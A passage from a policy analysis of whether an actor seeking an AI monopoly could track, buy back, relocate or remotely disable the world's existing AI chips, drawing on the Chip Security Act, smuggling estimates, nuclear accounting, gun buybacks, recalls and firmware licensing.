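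The monopolist's list would also have to show who was using each machine as well as where it was because, as TecnoAndroid notes, a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any chips.

### The Chip Security Act

American law may soon require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect whether an advanced AI chip sent abroad has ended up in a country such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill earlier in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

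In early December 2026 the measure was close to becoming law. Eastland wrote in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass that bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

The final text may differ in its details from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga offered in the House in June. That version accepts a ping test like the one described above, in which a chip answers a trusted server. It also accepts regular on-site audits, or a statement from a reliable American company that it still controls all its chips. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip, with its location and current user, and could require companies to report any chip whose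 location they failed to confirm.

This would be the beginning of a government chip registry, but it would leave large gaps for a monopolist. Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is, and chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards. Chips need a working check only when somebody exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. A chip that was already abroad and stayed with its owner would not need one, although the department's separate power to verify the location of exported chips might cover it.

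The original 2025 bill, in the text from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave the department 180 days to require location verification. Huizenga's version allows a year and says it does not direct the department to require physical changes to the hardware. Software checks are useful to a monopolist because they can reach chips that already exist, but the chips' owners have more ways to interfere with them than with checks built into the hardware.

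### How many chips escape export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have kept bringing them in. The amount smuggled gives some idea of what a monopolist's controls might miss. Estimates of that amount differ greatly, mainly because some count only documented deals and others try to cover the whole trade.

C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, took the first approach. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moving through regional trade routes. That would buy about 500 H100s at $25,000 to $30,000 each. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating, but these purchases do not prove that the chips went to China.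 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia says it has counted all of the company's GPUs.

Prosecutors and officials have cited larger numbers. In 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the bill to pay informants, refers to at least eight smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. Together those would total at least $800 million, about the price of 30,000 H100s.

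Other estimates try to include undetected deals. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a central estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, based largely on reported deals and other indirect signs. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, from contracts, company filings and people who knew of the deals, that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At H100 prices that would be 33,000 to 40,000 chips, about the same yearly rate as the paper's central estimate. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the newest chips cost more than H100s, so the same money would buy fewer of them, and because both estimates depend on what people in a secret trade chose to reveal.

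Scher and colleagues think between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. They don't show how they arrived at this range, but it is consistent with a few years of smuggling at the rate Grunewald and Fist estimate.

If they are right, the smuggled chips equal 0.5 to 5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, which is 5 to 50 times the 0.1 per cent that the monopolist missed in the earlier example. The width of the range is at least as discouraging, because after several years of investigations outside experts still can't say whether the missing chips would fill one very large data centre or ten. A monopolist with Nvidia's sales records could probably narrow the range, though the records would not show every resale.

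A monopolist would probably enforce its controls harder than the United States has. The Commerce Department's export bureau is small, and chips remain legal to buy in most countries. But smugglers can still be exposed when they buy chips or move them across borders, while someone who already owned chips when the controls began would only have to keep quiet about them. A hostile state's unlisted stock would also include chips it had imported legally or made itself. Based on Epoch AI's shares, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, twice the top of the smuggling range.

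### Nuclear material accounting

Governments have decades of practice at proving that dangerous material is not missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the records of nuclear plants in most countries. Inspectors start with the amount of material present at the beginning of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what the plant holds at the end. The difference is the material unaccounted for.

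The gap between recorded and measured plutonium is rarely zero, because plutonium sticks to pipes, ends up in waste and is hard to measure. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can handle 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the US Department of Energy reported a gap of 2.8 tonnes between its records and its stocks, enough for 350 bombs, which it attributed mostly to errors in measurement and bookkeeping.

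Chips ought to be easier to account for than material that has to be estimated from samples and can get stuck in pipes, because chips can be counted individually. With serial numbers, a single data centre's records could exactly match the chips it holds.

Existing chips would be harder to account for than nuclear material because there is no initial inventory to check against. Inspectors at a nuclear plant start with a measured stock that belongs to a state or a licensed company. Chipmakers had sold millions of accelerators to thousands of buyers, who were free to resell them, before anybody proposed a list. Chips are also harder to detect, because a chip in a box doesn't emit radiation that instruments can pick up, as plutonium does.

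Even accurate records cover only what the owner has declared. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. Iraq was also running a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in. A monopolist could similarly get every declared data centre to account for its chips and still miss chips that were never declared.

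### Canada's gun registry

Guns are a closer comparison than plutonium for hardware in private homes. A 1995 Canadian law required owners to register every rifle and shotgun, with a final deadline in 2003. The government had expected fees to cover all but about C$2 million of the cost. In 2002 the Auditor General reported that the whole firearms programme, which also licensed gun owners, would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and ordered its records destroyed.

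By then the registry listed about 7 million rifles and shotguns, but nobody knew how many existed. A survey for the government in 2000 estimated that just under 8 million guns of all kinds were in private hands, which would mean that most owners had complied. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated 12.7 million for 2017. Even allowing for guns sold in between, that suggests owners had left millions unregistered.

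The cost of a registry would not deter a monopolist. Registering 7 million guns for C$1 billion works out to about C$140 each. At that rate, registering the 172 million gaming cards in Jon Peddie Research's forecast would cost about C$25 billion, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres in a year.

Compliance with gun registries is an imperfect guide to compliance with a chip registry, because most AI accelerators belong to companies with accountants, insurers and a lot to lose. Such companies would probably register far more reliably than rural gun owners who resented the law. They would need to, because a registry that covered 90 per cent of accelerators would still leave out 2 million H100-equivalents.

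Owners of gaming cards would probably behave more like the gun owners, and many would not know which card they had. An unregistered card also matters much less than an unregistered rifle, which can kill someone on its own. An RTX 3060, for example, has about a fortieth of the speed of an H100.

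## Whether existing chips could be bought back, seized or moved

A monopolist that has found a chip can buy it, confiscate it, or have it moved to a monitored data centre, where the owner keeps title to it and uses it over a network. Buying takes only money, but an owner can refuse to sell. Confiscation takes police or soldiers, even if the owner is paid. Owners lose the least from relocation because they keep most of the use of their chips, but the monopolist then has to monitor what the chips run for as long as the arrangement lasts.

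### The MIRI draft's version

The MIRI draft relies mainly on relocation. Each state would have to bring every covered cluster (above 16 H100-equivalents) into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. It would also have to submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

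Most of the hardware would stay where it is. Scher and colleagues would let data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents keep operating under their current owners if inspectors could secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 would move to larger sites.

The scheme doesn't require governments to pay owners, but they could buy chips outright or offer cheap electricity at the monitored site. Scher and colleagues rate such offers as very useful for a government collecting clusters of 16 to 100 chips within its own borders, where records are poor and owners have to come forward, but only somewhat useful for checking on another country.

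A broken chip would count as a working one until the coalition's technical body certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. Otherwise an owner could report a chip as scrapped and keep it. Governments might pay a reduced price for broken chips, which would give owners a reason to hand them in.

The 120-day deadline conflicts with the draft's timetable for finding chips, which allows until the end of the second year for clusters of 16 to 100. Perhaps the 120 days are for owners who obey, and the two years are for finding the chips of those who don't. Scher and colleagues also accept that moving chips could take longer than finding them if states have to build more data-centre space.

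Moving the 12,500 small clusters in the earlier example within 120 days would mean moving just over 100 a day. Space probably wouldn't be the problem, because together they would hold 200,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the 300,000 or so that Epoch AI says are in xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis.

Relocation would give a monopolist more power than it would give a treaty body. A monopolist that controlled the buildings housing the relocated chips could cut off a rival's access to its chips at any time, without asking any other government. Rivals would know this when deciding whether to hand over their chips.

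### Legal powers in the United States

For the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest using eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this duty covers movable goods as well as land. Courts usually award the market value and leave out the profits the owner would have made with the property.

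The government could try to avoid paying by banning possession. In 2018 the Justice Department declared that bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun, were illegal and told owners to destroy them or hand them in without payment. A federal appeals court rejected a claim for compensation in 2021, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban in 2024 because the law on machine guns did not cover the devices. A ban on unregistered AI chips would be easier to defend if Congress passed it, but the large cloud companies could afford to fight it in court for years.

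A company seeking a monopoly has neither power, so it would need a government to act for it.

### States that refuse

American law does not reach most of the accelerators outside the United States, which probably amounted to about 5.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A foreign government could also forbid its companies to sell their chips.

The MIRI draft proposes escalating measures against states that refuse. They start with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, members could sabotage AI projects by cyberattack, seize clusters or destroy them by military force. A state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, send its covered clusters and chip-making equipment abroad or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to enforce. North Korea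 left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb and kept its programme despite UN sanctions.

A monopolist could use the same measures, but it would find fewer allies because it would keep the technology it denied to others. In a treaty to halt AI, the states imposing sanctions give up that technology too. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) reports that France's AI Commission accused President Biden's executive order on AI of reinforcing American dominance by slowing AI development abroad. That order mostly set reporting rules for companies, so a demand to hand over chips would presumably meet much stronger resistance, including from allies.

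Libya is the best example of a state giving up nuclear hardware under pressure. In December 2003 it agreed to abandon its nuclear weapons programme in return for better relations and an end to sanctions, and within weeks an American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. In 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm the country. Any government that a monopolist asked to surrender its chips would probably think of Libya too.

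Force would work best on the hardware that is easiest to find. Aircraft or missiles could destroy a data centre with 80,000 chips, but every other owner would then have reason to split up and hide their own. Collecting clusters of 100 chips would require control of the territory where they are kept. Attacking China, which has nuclear weapons, would risk a catastrophic war and still leave some chips outside the monopolist's control.

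Trade may be the monopolist's best way to acquire existing chips. A country with a few thousand chips might give them up for guaranteed access to a much better AI system than it could build itself. The offer would appeal least to states that fear depending on the monopolist, which are also the states most likely to build a rival.

### The price of the accelerators

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, buying the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would cost $625 billion.

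This is probably too high, because newer chips give more speed for the money. IntuitionLabs, which compiled prices from trade guides around August 2026, puts Nvidia's B200 at $30,000 to $50,000. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so that is $12,000 to $20,000 per H100-equivalent. Used chips also cost less. HOBI's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, a blog post from a firm that handles retired equipment, cites $15,000 to $20,000 for H100-class chips. Neither source is strong, but the two ranges are close.

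The table applies these prices to the stock at the end of 2025 and to a middle estimate of 55 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026.

| Price used | Per H100-equivalent | Stock at end of 2025 | Stock at end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, H100 in 2025 | $31,000 | $625 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| Used H100 | $15,000–20,000 | $300–400 billion | $0.8–1.1 trillion |
| New B200 | $12,000–20,000 | $240–400 billion | $0.7–1.1 trillion |

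Nvidia's accounts can be used to roughly check the figure of $300 billion to $400 billion for all makers' chips. Epoch AI's tabulation of the company's revenue from AI computing between early 2022 and October 2025 adds up to about $264 billion. Nvidia supplied over 60 per cent of the stock, so the figure is roughly what buyers originally paid.

These prices exclude the buildings, cooling and power equipment, which would lose much of their value without the chips. A rich state could still afford the purchase. Epoch AI expects the AI industry's capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, so the end-2025 stock of chips would cost less than one year of that spending.

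Most monopolists would not need to buy every existing chip. An American government could leave domestic chips in place under supervision and try to buy only the 5.6 million H100-equivalents abroad, which would cost about $70 billion to $175 billion at $12,000 to $31,000 each. The large domestic owners would also be easy to negotiate with because there are so few of them.

A voluntary purchase would probably cost more than the table shows. Owners who saw that the monopolist needed nearly every chip could hold out for a higher price, and the last few thousand chips would be the most expensive. Owners who wanted to build a rival AI would not sell at any price.

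### The price of the gaming cards

Gaming cards would cost much less. Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 at $329 in 2021. At that average price, the 172 million cards in Jon Peddie Research's forecast would cost about $57 billion. At $200 each they would cost $34 billion, and at $500 each $86 billion. Many old cards would sell for less than $200, but an owner who had to give one up might reasonably expect enough money for a replacement.

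If these cards equal 5 to 10 million H100s in speed, as estimated earlier, $57 billion works out to about $6,000 to $11,000 per H100-equivalent. Buying the cards would be slightly cheaper than buying accelerators, but far less useful to the monopolist, because cards in separate homes are much harder for a rival to use together.

Collecting the cards might cost more than buying them. Even if the owners came forward, someone would have to receive, check, pay for and destroy 172 million cards. New Zealand's gun buyback, described below, cost up to NZ$35 million to administer and took in about 60,000 guns, or nearly NZ$600 a gun (about US$380 at the exchange rate of the time). At that rate, processing the cards would cost roughly $65 billion, more than buying them at $329 each. The actual cost should be lower, because cards are safer to handle than guns and owners could post them.

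### Why lost use may cost more than the hardware

An accelerator can earn its purchase price in little more than a year. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists a rental price of $2.82 an hour for an H100 in 2026. A chip rented around the clock at that price brings in about $24,700 a year, before electricity and other running costs. A payment of $31,000 would therefore cover about 15 months of rent.

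SemiAnalysis lists B200 rents at $3.68 an hour, or about $1.47 for each H100-equivalent. At these two rates, the 16 million H100-equivalents probably running at the end of 2025 would bring in between $200 billion and $400 billion a year at full use. Two years of lost rent would roughly equal the price of the whole stock.

One recent contract suggests some users will pay even more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. Buying the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 at $31,000 each would cost about $9 billion. The comparison is loose because the rent also covers an unstated part of Colossus 2 and Epoch thinks it may include a large premium.

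The loss would also fall on people who would not be compensated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI serves around a billion people, mostly on rented hardware. If a government took the chips and paid their owners, the money would go to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. OpenAI would lose its product, and its customers would lose a service that many of them rely on at work.

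Lost use may be worth much less. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar argues that older chips lose value quickly because each new generation does more work for the same electricity. H100 rents had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.10 by December 2025, which he thought barely covered running costs. If he is right, a monopolist could wait and buy old chips cheaply.

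Rents then rose again in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. Kshirsagar's argument also depends on better chips continuing to reach the market. A monopolist that kept new chips for itself would make the old ones scarcer and raise the price it had to pay for them.

Moving the chips would avoid most of this cost. Sixteen H100s earn about $1,100 a day at the 2026 rate, so a month out of service would cost the owner around $32,000, about 6 per cent of their purchase price. Owners with confidential data might still object. Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist monitoring even when it reveals little, citing Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI unlock a suspect's iPhone.

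### Gun buybacks in Australia and New Zealand

In April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Australia's governments agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought them from their owners over about a year. They collected around 640,000 guns and paid a little over A$300 million, or nearly A$500 each. A temporary increase in a health levy on incomes raised the money. The economists Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill estimated in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (2010) that the buyback removed about a fifth of all the guns in the country.

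Nobody knows what share of the banned guns Australia collected, because several states had not registered rifles and shotguns. Australia's criminal intelligence agency later estimated that owners still held about 260,000 illegal guns. Another amnesty in 2017 brought in 57,000 guns of all kinds.

New Zealand did something similar in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Police collected about 60,000 newly banned guns in five months and paid owners just over NZ$100 million, at 25 to 95 per cent of each gun's price when new, depending on its condition. A gun owners' organisation estimated that the country had about 170,000 of the banned guns, which would mean that owners handed in only about a third. That estimate may have been too high, but the Auditor-General concluded in 2020 that nobody could say how well the scheme had worked because nobody knew how many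 of the guns there had been.

Owners had several reasons to comply. They received a reasonable price, and anyone who kept a banned gun in New Zealand risked up to five years in prison. Many were also shocked by the killings and accepted that the guns were dangerous. Most could keep hunting or shooting with a gun that was still legal.

Graphics card owners would respond to payment for much the same reasons. Penalties would probably work less well, because police rarely have a reason to search a home for a computer part and juries might balk at jailing a teenager for keeping one. Unless somebody had used gaming cards to cause a disaster comparable to Port Arthur, many owners would also see the scheme as a powerful government or company taking their property to protect its own lead.

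The monopolist could make collecting existing cards easier by offering a good substitute, such as games streamed from a data centre or a new card that runs games but blocks AI work. At the pace of sales in late 2025, supplying the replacement cards would take nearly four years.

Companies that own accelerators are more likely than gun owners to obey a clear law, particularly if they are paid. But the monopolist might need to account for as much as 99.98 per cent of the accelerators, and neither gun buyback gives reason to expect a rate that high.

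### The Takata airbag recall

Airbags made by the Japanese company Takata could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car because the propellant broke down over years of heat and humidity. The faulty inflators have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Carmakers began recalling them in 2008, and the recall grew to cover about 67 million inflators in American cars and around 100 million worldwide. Press reports at the time of Takata's bankruptcy in 2017 put the cost at about $10 billion, or roughly $100 an inflator.

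By late 2020, according to the US road safety regulator, manufacturers had replaced or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million recalled inflators. About a quarter remained after twelve years, although carmakers had added many of them to the recall only in later years and some repairs had to wait for parts.

The conditions for a recall were unusually good. Carmakers knew which cars had the inflators, and states keep records of who owns each car. The repair was free, the owner got an equivalent part, and leaving the old one in place could be fatal. Honda says it has tried hundreds of millions of times to reach customers, including by visiting their homes. Still, many owners never booked the repair, and the oldest cars were often the hardest to trace because they had been resold several times.

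A recall of graphics cards without payment would probably do worse than Takata's airbag recall, because the cards do not endanger their owners and no government records who has them. Paying owners would improve the result, since the Takata recall offered drivers only a safer car. A scheme that matched Takata's 75 per cent would still leave 43 million of the 172 million cards in private hands. At 3 to 6 per cent of the speed of an H100 each, those cards would together equal 1.3 to 2.6 million H100s.

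### The Montreal Protocol and chemicals left in use

By contrast, members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987 agreed to stop making chemicals that damage the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. Rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The treaty did not require anyone to collect the CFCs already inside equipment and buildings, which specialists call "banks".

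In a 2005 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the protocol's technical panel estimated that the banks still held about 2.4 million tonnes of CFCs in 2002, mostly in foam. Some countries required technicians to recover the gas from old refrigerators, but much of the stock stayed where it was and slowly leaked. The protocol's fund for developing countries has spent several billion dollars, but mainly to help factories and users change to other chemicals, so there is no comparable figure for the cost of collecting a bank.

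The ban on CFCs required almost nothing of the public. People kept their refrigerators until they broke, and the new ones used a different chemical and worked just as well. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so they had a reason to support the ban. The main resistance came from people who needed CFCs to refill old equipment. In the United States, the price of the coolant used in older cars rose many times over, and smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes from countries that could still make it.

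The protocol succeeded despite the banks. *Quantifying contributions of chlorofluorocarbon banks to emissions and impacts on the ozone layer and climate* (Lickley et al., 2020) estimates that leaks from the remaining banks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole by about six years, and that collecting and destroying the banks in 2000 would have prevented a great deal of damage.

The MIRI draft would similarly let owners keep any set of chips up to 16 H100-equivalents outside the monitored sites, as long as they did not combine it into something larger. Gamers would have an even easier time than refrigerator owners, since they would not need a substitute until a card failed. A monopolist could therefore leave the cards in place with almost no political backlash.

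But uncollected CFCs are less of a problem than uncollected chips. Each tonne leaks only once and adds a small amount to the total damage. A chip can be used again and again for years, and a group of chips may be harmless until somebody connects enough of them to train or run a dangerous model.

Leaving the banks in use also made cheating harder to spot. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. The researchers first had to work out whether the gas was leaking from old foam and equipment or coming from new, illegal production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. An inspector holding a chip could tell old from new more easily, because its model name and serial number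 can reveal when it was made. But from outside the building, a cluster of old chips the monopolist had allowed would look much like a cluster of new ones.

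## Whether existing chips could be disabled remotely

An off command sent over the internet might reach chips that inspectors don't know about, so the monopolist wouldn't have to search for them. But to disable a device that its owner wants to keep using, the monopolist needs a channel to the device (such as an internet connection or regular software updates), a command that the device must obey, and a mechanism that the owner cannot remove or bypass, even with physical possession of the device and plenty of time.

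Most AI chips already sold run only firmware that their maker has signed. The maker could therefore write firmware that turns them off, but it has no sure way of getting that firmware onto a chip whose owner doesn't want it.

### How a chip checks its own software

The manufacturer signs each version of a chip's firmware to stop anyone else from replacing it. It keeps a secret number, the private key, and builds a matching public key into every chip. Before releasing new firmware, it computes a short number from the file, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The chip computes the hash again, uses the public key to check it against the signature, and rejects the file if they don't match. Changing even one character in the file changes the hash, so an altered file needs a new signature, which nobody can make without the private key.

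Secure boot repeats this check each time the device starts. A small program built into the chip at the factory runs first. It checks the signature on the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on until the whole system is running. Many chips also store the lowest firmware version they will accept, so an owner can't avoid a new rule by reinstalling older firmware.

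Attestation lets a remote server check what software a chip is running, as Fleet Intelligence does on Nvidia's newest chips. The server sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints of its software, so replaying an old answer would fail.

These features control which software runs on a chip, but they don't limit how long the owner may use it, whereas an expiring licence would. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version called offline licensing. The chip's owner asks the licensing authority for permission to do a certain amount of computation. If the authority agrees, it signs a licence for that one chip, which the owner loads onto the chip, from a memory stick if necessary. The chip checks the signature and counts down as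 it performs operations. When the count reaches zero, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

An owner can avoid an off command by unplugging the network cable. That doesn't help if the chip needs a licence that must be renewed, because the chip stops working when the licence runs out.

The size of the licence limits what someone could do with stolen or hidden chips. If a rival seized 1,000 H100s with fresh licences, keeping the rival below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP would require each licence to allow at most 10^21 FLOP, which an H100 at full speed would use up in about 12 days. For 10,000 chips, the licences would have to run out in just over a day. Renewing licences for 20 million chips every 12 days would require issuing about 20 a second, which an ordinary computer system could easily do.

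### What existing devices can do

According to CNAS, chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features such schemes need. The table shows roughly which features the main kinds of hardware have and whether a device needs anyone's permission to keep working.

| Hardware | Signed firmware and secure boot | Attestation to an outside server | Continuing permission |
|---|---|---|---|
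| Ampere accelerators (A100) | Yes | Little or none | None |
| Hopper accelerators (H100, H200) | Yes | In a special secure mode | None |
| Blackwell accelerators (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes | None |
| Nvidia gaming cards since 2014 | Yes, for the main firmware | Little or none | None |
| iPhones | Yes | Yes | Only to reactivate after a reset |
| Current consoles | Yes | Yes, for online services | Mainly for online services |

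The H100 was the first Nvidia chip to offer confidential computing, a mode that hides data from the server's owner and can prove to a customer that it is switched on. An H100 can therefore attest, although Fleet Intelligence doesn't use that ability. Blackwell chips have the broadest support, but the B200 and B300 supply only a little over a third of the computing speed in Epoch AI's count up to late 2025. Most of the rest comes from older Nvidia chips and other makers.

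The last column matters most to a monopolist, and none of the accelerators or gaming cards needs continuing permission to run. Nvidia sells licences for software that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. That software restricts performance without a valid licence, but only owners who use it need one.

Phones come much closer to having an off-switch. Since 2013 Apple has offered Activation Lock, which ties an iPhone to its owner's account. If a thief erases the phone, it won't work again until it contacts Apple's servers and someone enters the owner's password. Consoles depend on their makers for online play and updates, and since 2025 Nintendo's American user agreement has allowed the company to make a console permanently unusable if its owner breaks the rules. But the monopolist would have the least need to disable phones and consoles, because they are the least useful part of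 the stock for AI.

The monopolist would also have a great deal of control over chips inside cooperating companies. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) cites two people who said Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Google could turn those chips off with its ordinary management software or cut their power, so the monopolist wouldn't need a special switch for them.

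### Why chips already sold would keep working

An accelerator needs electricity, cooling and a driver (the software a computer uses to operate it), but it doesn't need the internet. Someone can copy an open-weight model onto a disk, carry it to a building with no network connection and run it there for years. No remote command would reach those chips, and an owner with something to hide would have good reason to keep them offline.

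Updates also need the owner's consent. TRT World reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's location feature would be an optional update that customers install themselves, starting with Blackwell chips, and that Nvidia was looking for ways to support Hopper and Ampere. Fleet Intelligence is read-only, so Nvidia would have to replace it with a program that could carry commands, and owners would have to install that too.

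James Petrie gives the most hopeful estimate for a monopolist in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a paper on offline licensing. He argues that chipmakers could add licensing to some existing chips within a year through a firmware update. The chip would need signed firmware, protection against reverting to older versions, and a small secure memory to record how much of the licence remains. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. Petrie accepts that someone with physical access could still attack the chip, but thinks such attacks might need expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

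If he is right, the monopolist would need owners to install only one update. After that, the chips would require licences, and the version check would prevent owners from returning to earlier firmware. But a government that expected a monopolist to lock the country's chips could issue a single order telling every data centre there to stop installing firmware from abroad. The data centres would miss later security fixes, which matter less on an isolated network.

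The monopolist could try to hide the lock in a routine update before anyone became suspicious. That would catch owners who update regularly, most of them cloud companies the monopolist could reach anyway, but it would miss isolated clusters. The plan would also require many engineers to keep a secret, and it would probably work only once, because other owners would stop updating their chips as soon as one group of chips stopped working.

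### How long stronger mechanisms would take

CNAS warns that commercial chip security is not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. Its designers mostly wanted to keep out hackers and thieves, who have far less opportunity to tamper with a chip than its owner does.

The best-known estimate of how long it would take to develop better mechanisms is in *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), an earlier CNAS report. The forecasting post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* builds on that report and sorts the possible mechanisms by the protection they give. Firmware updates could provide basic licensing within months, but with weak security. Hardware that shows visible signs of tampering would be more secure, provided that inspectors occasionally check for them. Hardware that withstands attacks by a state would take four to eight years to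 develop, according to the CNAS report. The post subtracts about a year for progress since that report, but notes that the amount of progress is unclear.

These times cover development only. For existing chips, someone would also have to attach the new component to each server. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites an estimate that installing one such component would take two to four years if everything goes smoothly. According to the paper, retrofits that reveal tampering could be widespread in major data centres by about 2030 to 2034, allowing a year for governments to draft the rules. It presents these dates as feasible but doesn't predict that they will be met.

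A retrofit would help a monopolist less than it would help a treaty body. The installer has to find the chip and get into the building, and a monopolist who can do that could take the chip away. If the added component only reveals tampering, inspectors also have to keep coming back to check it. Scher and colleagues accept this in their own scheme, which would start by giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. They would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms later, mainly so that owners could use their chips more freely and with fewer visits.

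Researchers have worked on retrofits since the CNAS report, but progress has been slow. One project aimed to build a secure processor inside a protective case that would monitor the data entering and leaving an AI chip and enforce rules on it. Its developers showed an early prototype in November 2024, and two funders gave the wider effort about $4 million. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the project had stalled by early 2026 because hardware security costs a lot and brings in little revenue. Two start-ups were still working on related products. Tamper Sec makes physical protection that can be added to existing servers, and Earendil is developing a device that destroys the hardware if someone tampers with it.

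Proposals for new chips are more ambitious. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block would check the licence independently and could stop the part of the chip around it, so an attacker would have to defeat a great many of them. CNAS also describes a limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would prevent large training runs but leave small groups of chips usable. Both ideas would help a monopolist control chips it has yet to sell, but the security blocks could not be added to finished chips.

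### Foster's licensing proposal

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, has pushed harder for an off-switch than any other American politician. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported AI chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence, though he acknowledged that stopping them would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only tracking. As Infobae points out, it would show where a diverted chip was but wouldn't let anyone disable it.

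Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review in November, reports that he intends to try again in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that "of course" the company could carry out the measures in the Chip Security Act. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed it. Even if his account is accurate, it concerns tracking, so it is only weak evidence of whether Nvidia could build a lock that resists tampering by the chip's owner.

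A licensing law could work well inside the United States, where cloud companies would face prosecution if they ran unlicensed chips. It could also require Nvidia to build licensing into every new accelerator. For chips already abroad, Congress could order Nvidia to write licensing firmware, but it couldn't make foreign owners install it.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia argues that its chips have no kill switch and never should. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips had hidden access. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied it in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as PC Gamer recounts in *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*.

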